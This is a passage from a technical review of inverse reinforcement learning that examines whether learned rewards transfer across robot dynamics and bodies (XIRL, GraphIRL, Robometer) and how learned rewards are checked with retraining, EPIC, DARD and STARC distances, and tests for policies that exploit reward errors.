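| GAIL with a replay buffer | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Policies trained on DARL's reward did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, and sometimes learned faster. On HalfCheetah, a reward learned without the penalty on the codes worked under normal gravity, but the robot learned nothing from it when gravity changed.

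State-only AIRL did much worse here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, although both teams used PPO to learn the reward. The teams changed the environment in different ways, and a state-only reward can't include these robots' usual penalty for large motor commands. Luo and colleagues also took each baseline's reward from its final discriminator. If they used AIRL's full discriminator reward, with the old policy frozen inside it, AIRL was at a serious disadvantage.

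DARL has no guarantee, and it doesn't solve the problem that a state-action reward can't be determined from one environment. Its penalty also conflicts with its purpose, because a robot's next state is usually very similar to its current one, so a code with no information about the next state would contain almost none about the current state. This may be why the method is so sensitive to the strength of the penalty, which Luo and colleagues set separately for each robot, from 0.0003 for Hopper to 1 for Ant. Choosing that strength would be hard without knowing the true reward. When they varied the damping of the joints as well as gravity, the Ant trained on DARL's reward did much worse than one that reused the old policy.

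### If the recordings contain only states

The two-expert theorem assumes that the learner knows both experts' policies. The learner can recover them from state-only demonstrations if it knows the dynamics and if, in every state, the actions' next-state probabilities are linearly independent. Otherwise, the rank condition may not be enough even when it holds.

The corridor with normal and swapped wiring is a case of this. With recorded actions, the two experts determine the reward up to a constant. But the following reward makes both soft-optimal experts move between the cells with exactly the same probabilities as the true reward does:

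| Cell | Left | Stay | Right | True reward for any action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.79 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.21 | 1.50 | 1 |

Recorded actions would reveal the error. With normal wiring, when the robot is on the charger, an expert with this reward would press "right" 3.6 times as often as "stay", while the real expert presses them equally often. Both actions leave the robot on the charger, so the two experts look the same in a state-only recording.

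The difference matters if someone puts a spring on the end wall, so that pressing "right" on the charger throws the robot back to cell 2. For a robot that starts on the charger, the learned reward totals 5.8 for shuttling between cells 2 and 3, and 2.1 for parking. A robot that maximises the learned reward will therefore shuttle, and collect 5.3 in true reward instead of 10.

The situation is better when the reward is known to depend only on the state. An exactly soft-optimal expert's state transitions then determine its policy, as the previous section showed, so the results for unlimited data still hold. The Õ(1/n) guarantee of Villin and colleagues also holds if the features depend only on the state, because their method uses the demonstrations only to calculate the average total of each feature, and the states alone are enough for that. The learner still needs to know what its own actions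 do in every environment.

The principal-angle bounds also carry over, since they apply to any reward under which the experts are nearly optimal, however the learner found it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that their algorithm finds such a reward from recorded state-action pairs. If it considered only rewards that depend on state, each update would need just the experts' state frequencies, but they don't state a theorem for that version. For rewards that depend on actions, neither paper gives a finite-data guarantee from states alone.

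The robot experiments provide no direct evidence about state-only demonstrations, because Zhang and colleagues' discriminator uses the probability of each recorded action and DARL encodes the expert's actions along with the states. One could remove DARL's action encoder and average discriminators that take only states as input, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

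## Whether a learned reward carries over to a different body

A new body, unlike new dynamics alone, can change the variables that a learned reward takes as input. When researchers disabled two of the simulated Ant's legs or doubled their length, the robot's state was still the same list of joint angles and speeds, so they could apply the learned reward directly. But a reward learned from the joint angles of a person's arm can't be computed for a two-finger gripper, which has no elbow. The guarantees in the last two sections also assume that the expert and the learner share a set of states, so none of them applies until someone has matched one body's states to the other's.

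A matching is a function φ that maps each learner state s to an expert state φ(s). The learner can then use R(φ(s)) as its reward. Any mistake in φ becomes a mistake in that reward, even if R is exactly right.

### When a matching exists

Suppose the expert is the wheeled robot in the corridor and the learner is a walking robot, whose state consists of its cell and which foot is in front. The walking robot can step left, step right or step on the spot, and each step swaps its feet. If we ignore the feet, the two robots' moves match exactly. Every step changes the cell in the same way as one of the wheeled robot's moves, and every move of the wheeled robot has a step with the same effect. Each plan for one robot therefore has a counterpart for the other that earns the same reward, and the counterpart of a best plan is also a best plan.

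Real bodies often fail both conditions. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person is likely to scoop up all the pens and drop them in together, while a gripper may have to carry them one at a time. The two then match only at the beginning and the end, because the gripper has no state that corresponds to holding five pens, and the person's video never shows two pens in the cup and three on the table.

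A perfect matching can also be wrong. Suppose both robots in the corridor have wheels, and the learner matches its cells 1, 2 and 3 to the expert's cells 3, 2 and 1, swapping left and right. This matching fits every possible move, but the learner will park at the opposite end from the charger. The error doesn't show up in recordings of how the two bodies move, but a recording of both robots doing some other task, such as driving to the left-hand wall, can reveal it.

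### Early attempts

*Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) used *domain confusion*, which trains a discriminator's features so that they cannot be used to tell whether a frame came from the expert's environment or the learner's. Taken to its limit, this also removes signs of progress, such as the charger in the earlier corridor example. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2020) addressed differences in dynamics, body and viewpoint together. It uses tasks that both bodies have already performed to learn how their states and actions correspond, then uses that correspondence to transfer a policy, rather than a reward, for a new task.

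Other methods made the matching easier by assuming more. *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Devin and colleagues, 2017) paired frames by time, which works only if both bodies move through the task at the same speed. In the benchmark that Zakka and colleagues later built, one body takes 48 steps on average to finish its task and another takes 82, so pairing by time would match the first body's last frame with a frame 59% of the way through the second body's task. *Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (2020) instead used pairs of corresponding frames that people had labeled.

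### XIRL

Zakka and colleagues' method, XIRL, matches only how far each body has got. It has five steps:

1. Collect videos of several different bodies succeeding at the same task.
2. Train an image encoder that turns each frame into a short vector, or *embedding*, so that frames at the same stage of the task have similar embeddings.
3. Average the embeddings of the videos' final frames to get a goal embedding g.
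4. Freeze the encoder and define the reward as r(s) = −‖z(s) − g‖²/κ, where z(s) is the embedding of the current image and κ is the average distance from a video's first frame to the goal.
5. Train a new body on this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

XIRL needs no actions and no labels identifying the body in each video. Its reward depends only on the current image, so the method is state-only in both senses. It also produces a fixed reward, unlike the adversarial methods.

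Step 2 uses *temporal cycle-consistency*. Take frame t of video A, with embedding a_t, and find its match in video B as a weighted average of B's embeddings:

b̃ = Σₖ αₖ bₖ, where αₖ ∝ exp(−‖a_t − bₖ‖²).

Then go back from b̃ to video A with weights

βₖ ∝ exp(−‖b̃ − aₖ‖²).

The loss is the squared difference between the average frame number on return, Σₖ βₖ k, and the starting frame number, t.

### A cycle with small numbers

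Suppose the embeddings are single numbers. Video A shows a fast body and has three frames, embedded at 0, 2 and 4. Video B shows a slower body and has four frames, embedded at 0, 1, 2 and 4. For A's second frame, the weights on B's frames are 1%, 26%, 71% and 1%, so the match is at 1.74. Matching 1.74 back to A gives weights of 5%, 94% and 1% on A's frames, so the average frame number is 1.96 and the loss is about 0.002.

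The table compares this with an encoder that also records which body is in the picture, which adds 10 to every embedding in B.

| Embeddings of video B | A's frame 1 returns to | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 4 | 1.06 | 1.96 | 2.98 | 0.002 |
| 10, 11, 12, 14 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.67 |

In the second row, all of A's frames match B's first frame, which is in turn closest to A's last frame. The loss therefore pushes the encoder to ignore the difference between the bodies and represent the stage of the task. It also penalises an encoder that gives every frame the same embedding, because all three frames would then return to 2, for an average loss of 0.67.

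With the first encoder, g and κ are both 4, so the slow body's four frames receive rewards of −4, −2.25, −1 and 0.

However, the loss would be exactly the same if B's embeddings ran backwards, as 4, 2, 1 and 0, because reversing a video changes neither calculation. This is the mirror-image matching from the corridor. In practice, the images usually prevent it. A finished task looks much the same whichever body did it, and because a single encoder processes all the videos, it tends to give similar images similar embeddings.

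### Results on bodies held out of training

Zakka and colleagues built a benchmark called X-MAGICAL, in which an agent sweeps three blocks into a zone on a flat surface. The agent has one of four bodies, which are a short, a medium and a long stick, and a round gripper with two movable arms. The long stick can push all the blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time. The benchmark includes 1,000 successful demonstrations for each body.

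In each of four experiments, the encoder was trained on three of the bodies, and the fourth learned the task from the resulting reward. XIRL did clearly better than the other learned rewards, which included a classifier for final frames and an encoder trained to separate frames by time within each video. The fourth body also learned at least as quickly with XIRL as with the environment's own reward, the fraction of blocks in the zone. That reward stays at zero until the first block reaches the zone, while XIRL's increases with progress toward that point.

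These results show that a learned reward can be used to train a body that was absent from the reward's training videos, but the new bodies were not very different from the old ones. Three of the four bodies are sticks, and the medium stick is between the other two in length. All four appear in the same workspace, filmed from directly above, and the true reward depends only on where the blocks are.

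A harder test used videos of people pushing an object to teach a simulated robot arm. XIRL learned faster than Reinforcement Learning with Videos and did not need the labelled pairs of frames that method requires. The team also filmed nine kinds of hand and tool moving pens from one cup to another, which took from 11 seconds with a bare hand to 38 seconds with a pair of clamps. The learned reward gave about half the full score to a hand that left the pens in the first cup. The team did not train a policy on those videos or on a physical robot.

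### Objects and their relations

XIRL's encoder works on whole images, so it can fail when the new environment looks different. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) introduces GraphIRL, which replaces the image with a graph. A detector draws a box around each object and around the hand or gripper. Each box becomes a node, described by its corners and its distances to the other boxes. One small network processes each node, another processes every pair, and the average of the results is the embedding. GraphIRL otherwise uses the same cycle-consistency loss as XIRL and almost the same reward.

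When both the pushing body and the blocks' colours, shapes and sizes were new in X-MAGICAL, GraphIRL succeeded 58% of the time with the gripper, compared with 35% for XIRL. With the long stick, GraphIRL succeeded 99% of the time and XIRL 56%. The two methods did about equally well when the blocks' appearance did not change.

Kumar and colleagues also learned rewards from videos of people doing three tasks, used those rewards to train policies for a simulated robot arm, and ran the policies on a real arm. The table gives the success rates.

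| Task | Hand-written reward | XIRL | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, simulated | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Push, simulated | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Reach, real | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Push, real | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Peg in box, real | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.53 |

The paper highlights that GraphIRL beat the hand-written reward at pushing on the real robot. With 15 trials per method, it succeeded nine times against seven, which could easily be chance. The simulated result is stronger, but the hand-written reward for pushing was easy to improve on because it measured only the distance between the object and its goal, and gave the arm no credit for approaching the object.

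The advantage over XIRL is much larger because a box around a hand and a box around a gripper give the encoder similar input, which removes most of the difference between the bodies before training begins. But boxes leave out other information too, such as how hard the hand is gripping. The method also depends on accurate boxes. During training, the simulator supplied the objects' exact positions, which a physical robot would have to estimate.

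### When some demonstrations fail

XIRL takes the last frame of every video as an example of success. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested what happens when this is false. They made demonstrations of varying quality in X-MAGICAL by adding random actions to good policies. They trained the encoder on 200 demonstrations from each of three bodies, then used the resulting reward to train the medium stick.

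XIRL's performance collapsed, and the medium stick could not get even one block close to the zone. The encoder had learned the wrong thing. The goal embedding was not at fault, because Mattson and colleagues had calculated it from frames known to show success. Cycle-consistency training matches every frame to a counterpart, so the end of a failed video has to match something in a successful one, and the easiest match is the end. Consistent with this, the learned reward jumped towards the end of a failed attempt.

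They then compared several ways of using feedback about quality:

- **Preferences.** A network learns a reward directly from 5,000 comparisons of two videos, which may show different bodies.
- **Buckets.** Ratings sort the videos into 18 groups of similar quality, and cycle-consistency compares only videos in the same group.
- **Triplets.** Rankings of three videos train the encoder, which then supplies a distance to the goal as in XIRL.

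| Method | Agreement with the true ranking | Policy for the medium stick |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | 0.78 | Pushed in all three blocks |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 0.61 | Failed |
| Preferences | 0.80 | Much better than XIRL on mixed videos |
| Buckets | 0.52 | Slightly worse than preferences |
| Triplets | 0.44 | Poor |

The middle column is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposites. It poorly predicted how well the final policy performed. On mixed data, Buckets ranked the test videos less accurately than XIRL but produced a far better policy, probably because a few badly scored states can ruin training without affecting many comparisons.

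Learning from preferences or buckets recovered much of the lost performance, but neither matched XIRL trained only on successes. The reward learned from preferences increased little once two blocks were in, so the stick pushed as many blocks as it could at once and then mostly left the rest. Buckets are more practical because they used about 600 ratings, while preferences used 5,000 comparisons.

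A program generated all the "human" feedback in this experiment from the true reward, so the results show that accurate feedback helps, but not that people would supply it. Every label also depended on how many blocks were in the zone, so the labels could not express a preference for a gentler sweep, which a person might have had.

### One reward model for many robots

XIRL and GraphIRL train a separate encoder for each task. Newer systems train one large model that takes a video and a written instruction as input and can score many tasks and robots. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes rapid growth in models that estimate progress. By November 2026, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had catalogued 114 methods for judging robot behaviour with pretrained models. Many of these methods predict success or compare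 attempts instead of measuring progress.

Robot videos rarely come with scores, so many teams score each frame by how far into the video it appears. *Large Reward Models* (2026) samples each video at every tenth of its length and labels the frames from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its 24 sources cover many robots, people handling objects and two simulators. Labeling frames this way puts fast and slow bodies on the same scale without matching frames, but it assumes that the task progresses steadily in every video.

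*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of label for expert demonstrations but adds training signals for worse ones. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model on over a million recordings of people and 21 robot bodies. The model learns to predict progress and to pick which of two videos better completes the instruction. Some pairs match a success with a failure, while others include a video of the wrong task or one played partly backwards to imitate lost progress.

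The test set contains 976 recordings of six bodies, counting human hands as one. Three of these bodies were absent from Robometer's training data. The first column of results measures whether scores rise steadily during successful videos, and the second measures whether final scores rank failed, partial and successful attempts correctly.

| Robometer's training | Rising scores (correlation) | Ranking of attempts (Kendall's tau) |
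|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

A model trained only on progress labels got almost perfect scores in the first column but was poor at telling good attempts from bad ones. Adding comparisons and failures doubled its ranking score. The full model also beat the best earlier one, which scored 0.88 and 0.50.

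These averages combine familiar and unfamiliar bodies, so they don't measure how much accuracy drops on a new body. Two other experiments used only robots missing from the training data. On a small arm called the SO-101, policies trained on a mixture of good and bad recordings succeeded 2.4 times as often with Robometer's rewards as with the best alternative. On a two-armed robot, the model selected useful clips from unlabelled recordings, and policies trained on those clips succeeded 4.5 times as often as policies trained on clips chosen by other methods. With 20 trials for each policy, the exact ratios are uncertain, but the rewards clearly had some value for bodies that were not in the training data.

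### Uneven accuracy across robots

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot body. Each model rated the end of an attempt from 1 to 5. Their own 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, but its error on a two-armed xArm robot was 1.39. Other models had equally uneven results across bodies. The test excluded tasks used in training but not bodies used in training, so a model's ratings can be inaccurate even for a body that is not new to it.

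In an experiment with their smaller model, the model learned little about failures on other robots from failures on one robot. Almost all the natural failures in the training data came from a single robot platform. Trained on these failures and only successful videos of other robots, the model had an error of 0.80 on that platform but 1.45 overall. They then created artificial failures from the other robots' successful videos by cutting them short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Adding these to the training data reduced the overall error to 0.85 and barely changed the error on the first platform. Part of this improvement is to be expected, because the test failures for the other robots were created in the same way.

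Despite these errors, the rewards were good enough to train real robots. One arm's success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80% with the larger RoboReward model, compared with 90% when a person supplied the reward. At moving a toy monkey onto a towel, it rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with human rewards. But in the Robometer experiments on another arm, RoboReward often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object. Training with RoboReward raised that arm's success rate from 20% to 55%, while training with Robometer raised it to 85%.

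### Progress is not the whole objective

All these rewards rely on different bodies leaving the world in similar states when they finish a task. A reward that scores progress toward a visible end state transfers because it ignores the many other differences between a hand, a gripper and a stick, but it also ignores much of what a person may care about.

Suppose a robot has to carry a plate across a table. It can take a quick route and knock over a bowl, or take a longer route that avoids the bowl. The table lists estimated progress at five moments and the true score, which is 1 for delivering the plate minus 1 for knocking over the bowl.

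| Route | Progress | Total of progress | Total change in progress | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Careful | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

If the robot is rewarded at every moment for its current progress, as it is in a scaled form with XIRL, it prefers the quick route, but only because that route is faster. If it is rewarded only for changes in progress, both routes get the same total. Rewarding changes is potential-based shaping with progress as the potential, and shaping cannot add a preference that was not already in the reward. Neither reward takes the bowl into account. The preference for speed may not even be the expert's, since labels based on a video's length treat fast and slow demonstrations alike.

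Inverse reinforcement learning in the stricter sense can do better, because it compares what the expert did with what the expert could have done. If a person always walks around a rug when the direct route is shorter, a learner that accounts for both routes can infer that the person wants to avoid the rug. XIRL doesn't make this comparison. It scores someone halfway round the rug as about halfway to the goal, and if no video shows a person on the rug, its score there depends on how the encoder extrapolates. A new robot may well get more reward by walking straight across. Although XIRL is called inverse reinforcement learning, it assumes that the expert's aim is to reach the final frame and learns how to measure the distance to it.

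Tests of recent models found the same weakness. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three general-purpose reward models with people's judgements of real robot attempts. On picking up and placing objects, the models ranked pairs of attempts the same way people did 72% to 77% of the time. On tool use, where the quality of the movement matters more, agreement was 52% to 62%, and guessing would give 50%. In one video, a two-armed robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl, despite an instruction not to, and all three models gave it high rewards. In another, two of the models kept raising their scores while nuts spilled off a plate.

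The main comparison used arms of a familiar type, so an unfamiliar body cannot explain the models' mistakes. Tian and colleagues attribute them to a shortage of recorded failures. Showing one model videos of real failures before asking for a score raised its accuracy on simple tasks by about 8%. Adding a moment-by-moment score for each failure raised accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. Written descriptions of the same failures barely helped.

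Better data should therefore fix some of the problem. A spill or a toppled bowl is visible whichever body causes it, so a model can learn to penalise it without matching one body to another. However, the survey by Liang and colleagues found that training on failures has not yet made these scores reliable from moment to moment. Of 27 systems tested on five robot bodies, the best scored the end of an attempt accurately enough to choose between whole recordings. During an attempt, their scores followed how far the robot had got through its motions more closely than the state of the task. One model compares earlier and later moments and should give a negative score when progress is lost, but it detected fewer than half of the cases in which the robot's progress was undone.

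Other preferences are harder to recover because they concern the body itself or are not visible. A camera does not record how hard a gripper squeezes, and the Robometer paper acknowledges that its model may miss failures caused by contact forces or an unstable grip until their effects are visible. It suggests training a separate output for safety, which would need its own labels. Effort is even harder to transfer. A person may avoid a movement because it strains the shoulder, but a robot without a shoulder has no obvious equivalent. Someone would first have to decide what counts as strain for the robot, which brings back the matching problem that progress rewards were designed to avoid.

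## How learned rewards are checked

Researchers often judge a learned reward by the policy trained on it, but a policy can behave perfectly even when its reward is wrong. Suppose the corridor robot's owner wants it on the charger in cell 3, and would rather have it in cell 2 than in cell 1, where it blocks a door. The true rewards for cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1 and 2. A robot that maximises learned rewards of 1, 0 and 2 will also drive to the charger from anywhere and stay there. The mistake becomes visible only if someone walls off the charger, because the robot then waits in cell 1 and blocks the door. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses an abstract version of this example to argue for testing the reward itself.

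Adversarial imitation trains a policy without a fixed reward, since the discriminator that supplies the reward changes throughout training. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) points out that the policy's value estimates are then based on rewards from earlier versions of the discriminator. It partly corrects for this by rescaling the rewards to a fixed mean and spread after each update.

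### Retraining on a frozen reward

The most direct test of a learned reward is to freeze it, discard the policy that trained alongside it and train a new policy from scratch. Gleave and colleagues did this in Fu and colleagues' point maze, with nine training runs per reward. The table shows average returns under the true reward, where values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
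|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Learned from comparisons of trajectories | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |

The policies trained alongside AIRL's rewards did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on those rewards failed even in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable for the moves the original policies made, but not for the different moves a new policy makes when starting from scratch. Fu and colleagues had found that their state-only reward transferred well in this maze, so the details of training evidently matter.

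If a learned reward can't train a new policy in its original environment, it was useful only to the policy that trained with it. If it can, but fails when the environment changes, it probably depends on the old dynamics or is wrong about situations that didn't arise before. Success in one new environment is limited evidence, because a different change may expose a different error.

The reinforcement learning algorithm can also cause either failure. Researchers can check for this by scoring the expert's recording and the new policy under the learned reward. If the policy scores lower than the recording, the algorithm has missed behaviour that the reward favours, and the test is inconclusive. If the policy scores higher but behaves badly, the reward is at fault. Training on the true reward is a useful but imperfect control. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe,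 Ellis and colleagues (2022) trained policies to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Just adding potential shaping to the true reward raised the average return from 9.6 to 12.0.

The length of training also matters. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on frozen rewards did well in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. On glucose monitoring, though, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used to learn the reward. The paper recommends training new policies for only as long as the original ones. That may be sensible in practice, but it makes the test easier to pass, because the test can then miss flaws in the reward that appear only with longer training.

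McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that training the original policy for longer can even produce a worse reward. They learned rewards for HalfCheetah from comparisons of trajectories, and trained the original policy for a total of between one and eight million steps. With more training, the original policy improved, but new policies trained on the frozen reward performed worse. This is probably because a skilled policy produces few examples of poor or mediocre behaviour, so the reward gives little guidance to an untrained policy. Expert demonstrations also lack such examples, though this experiment did not use them.

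### The EPIC distance

In a simulation with a known true reward, researchers can compare the two rewards without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other won't do, because shaping and rescaling change the numbers but not the best behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

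S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently. The averages estimate the typical reward for leaving s′, for leaving s, and overall. Shaping changes these averages by just enough to cancel its effect on R(s,a,s′).

Take the move from cell 2 to cell 3, with γ = 0.9 and all cells and actions equally likely. The true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give

1 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

Now add shaping with potentials of 0, 5 and 10. The reward for the move becomes 5, the average for leaving cell 3 becomes −3.5, and the average for leaving cell 2 and the overall average are both 0.5. The result is the same:

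5 + 0.9 × (−3.5) − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9.

In standard form, moves into cells 1, 2 and 3 are worth −0.9, 0 and 0.9, wherever they start. Under the wrong reward of 1, 0 and 2, the same moves are worth 0, −0.9 and 0.9. EPIC calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). If that set contains every action in every cell once, ρ is 0.5.

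| Learned reward | EPIC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50 | 0 |
| True reward plus shaping | 0 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0.5 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 |

EPIC therefore detects the error about the doorway even though the best policy in the original corridor is the same.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a policy that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

of the true return. D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is large if the chosen moves underrepresent those that the best policies make. The bound covers new dynamics as well, but it is very loose. For the corridor, with every combination of cell, action and next cell equally likely, it comes to about 5,600 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 20, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.004.

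### What DARD and STARC change

EPIC's averages include the reward for jumping straight from cell 1 to cell 3, which is impossible in the corridor. A learned reward can have any value there, because no training data covered the jump. Wulfe and colleagues therefore propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)].

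S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but those states are usually close together.

On Reacher, DARD ranked two learned rewards correctly and EPIC did not. A policy trained on a reward fitted directly to the shaped true reward scored 82.3, while a policy trained on a reward fitted to comparisons of trajectories scored 32.8. EPIC put the second reward closer to the truth (0.165, against 0.182 for the first), while DARD put the first closer (0.050, against 0.064 for the second). However, DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay similar. It also works poorly when every action leads to almost the same reward, as often happens when a robot chooses an action many times a second.

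Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances (the name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison) that also ignores S′-redistribution, meaning changes that preserve the average reward over next states. One version replaces R(s,a,s′) with

E[R(s,a,S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)],

where S′ is the random next state and V is the value of a fixed policy, such as acting at random, under the reward R. It then divides the result by its overall size before measuring the distance.

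Skalse and colleagues measure the possible loss as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst policies' returns. They prove that the worst-case loss lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. EPIC has no such guarantee because its bound depends on the magnitude of the rewards, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies have nearly the same return.

In randomly generated problems with 32 states, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Distances estimated from samples are less reliable. On Reacher, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 when it should have been zero, while the estimate for the true reward and its negative was 1.71. Such estimates can rank rewards, but the values themselves mean little. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition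 Sparsity* (2025) addresses how to compare rewards when the data include only a few of the possible transitions.

### Errors that a distance ignores

| Difference from the true reward | EPIC ignores it | DARD ignores it | STARC ignores it | Best policy unaffected by new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive rescaling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Potential shaping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same discount factor |
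| Rewards for impossible moves | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Other S′-redistribution | No | No | Yes | No |

STARC and EPIC give different distances for the earlier reward that adds 1,000 for pressing "right" in cell 2 and failing to move. In the original corridor this never happens, so the STARC distance from the true reward is zero. The EPIC distance, calculated as above, is 0.70. The nonzero EPIC distance is a useful warning if the floor may become slippery, but a false alarm if the corridor will never change.

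Skalse and colleagues calculate the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. This works when those dynamics are known in advance. EPIC is the more cautious choice for an unknown future environment, provided that the learned reward gives meaningful values to untried moves.

### Inspecting what a reward responds to

Researchers can also check a learned reward by changing the input and seeing how the reward changes. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, to form hypotheses about their learned rewards, then tested these on edited images. They fitted their rewards directly to the true reward on an expert's moves, which is easier than inferring a reward from demonstrations.

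In one grid world, an agent received a reward of 1 for covering a goal block, which could appear in either of two corners. A saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the move. Michaud and colleagues suspected that the learned reward was 1 whenever no goal block was visible. When they deleted the block from an image, the learned reward was close to 1, even though the agent had not reached the goal. The learned reward for reaching the original block fell to about 0 when they added a second one.

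Surprisingly, a policy trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a world that always had two goal blocks. Training on this reward would fail if an object could remove the goal blocks, because the agent would go to that object instead.

In the submarine game Seaquest, the learned reward responded mainly to the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. After Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the reward became much noisier, but a policy trained on it still scored 540, compared with 712 with the display present. In Breakout, the learned reward sensibly tracked the ball, yet a policy trained on it scored only 142, compared with 360 for one trained on the true reward. How sensible a learned reward looked did not reliably predict how well the policy would do.

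Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) similarly concluded in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that saliency maps for game-playing agents are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. Editing a single image also leaves out how rewards add up over time. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) instead explains a reward by comparing whole trajectories.

### Policies that exploit errors

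A reward can be accurate on every recorded state and still fail, because training steers a policy toward high rewards even in states that were not recorded. *CLARE* (2023) calls the underlying problem *reward extrapolation error*. Gleave and colleagues built an extreme case in the point maze by adding a large false reward near one remote spot to an otherwise unchanged true reward. The EPIC distance between the altered and true rewards was only 0.00005 on an expert's moves and 0.017 on random ones, but a policy trained on the altered reward scored −30.4. The distance rose to 0.40 on moves from a mixture of the expert and random policies, which sometimes reached the spot.

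McKinney and colleagues found that such false peaks can arise by accident. Their agent had to stay in one of two rooms, and the data contained little about the other. Some policies trained on a single reward network got almost no true return. Averaging five networks prevented these failures, because the networks rarely had a false peak in the same place.

Another remedy is to keep the policy near the demonstrations. In *Rank2Reward*, Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024) learn a measure of progress from video without actions by training a network to put frames in order. They warn that a policy can exploit this measure in unfamiliar states, so they multiply it by a power of D/(1 − D), where D is a discriminator's output. This makes the current policy safer to train, but the combined reward again changes with the learner.

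Malomgré and Simoens tried correcting a frozen reward directly in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026). Their reward comes from state-only demonstrations and is high when a network can accurately reconstruct the current state. Earlier experiments had found high rewards for states unlike the expert's. The new method searches for highly rewarded states in which some measurement lies outside the expert's range, then lowers the reward around them.

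These patches raised the average score on Ant from 3,974 to 4,816 but had little effect on Hopper and Swimmer. Results varied widely between runs. The policies also received the environment's own reward, so the experiment doesn't show that the patched reward is enough by itself. The range check also misses unusual combinations of individually normal measurements.

### When success hides the error

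A policy can exploit a learned reward in states that look ordinary. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. The table shows the policies' results on a real robot, with 120 trials per row.

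| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
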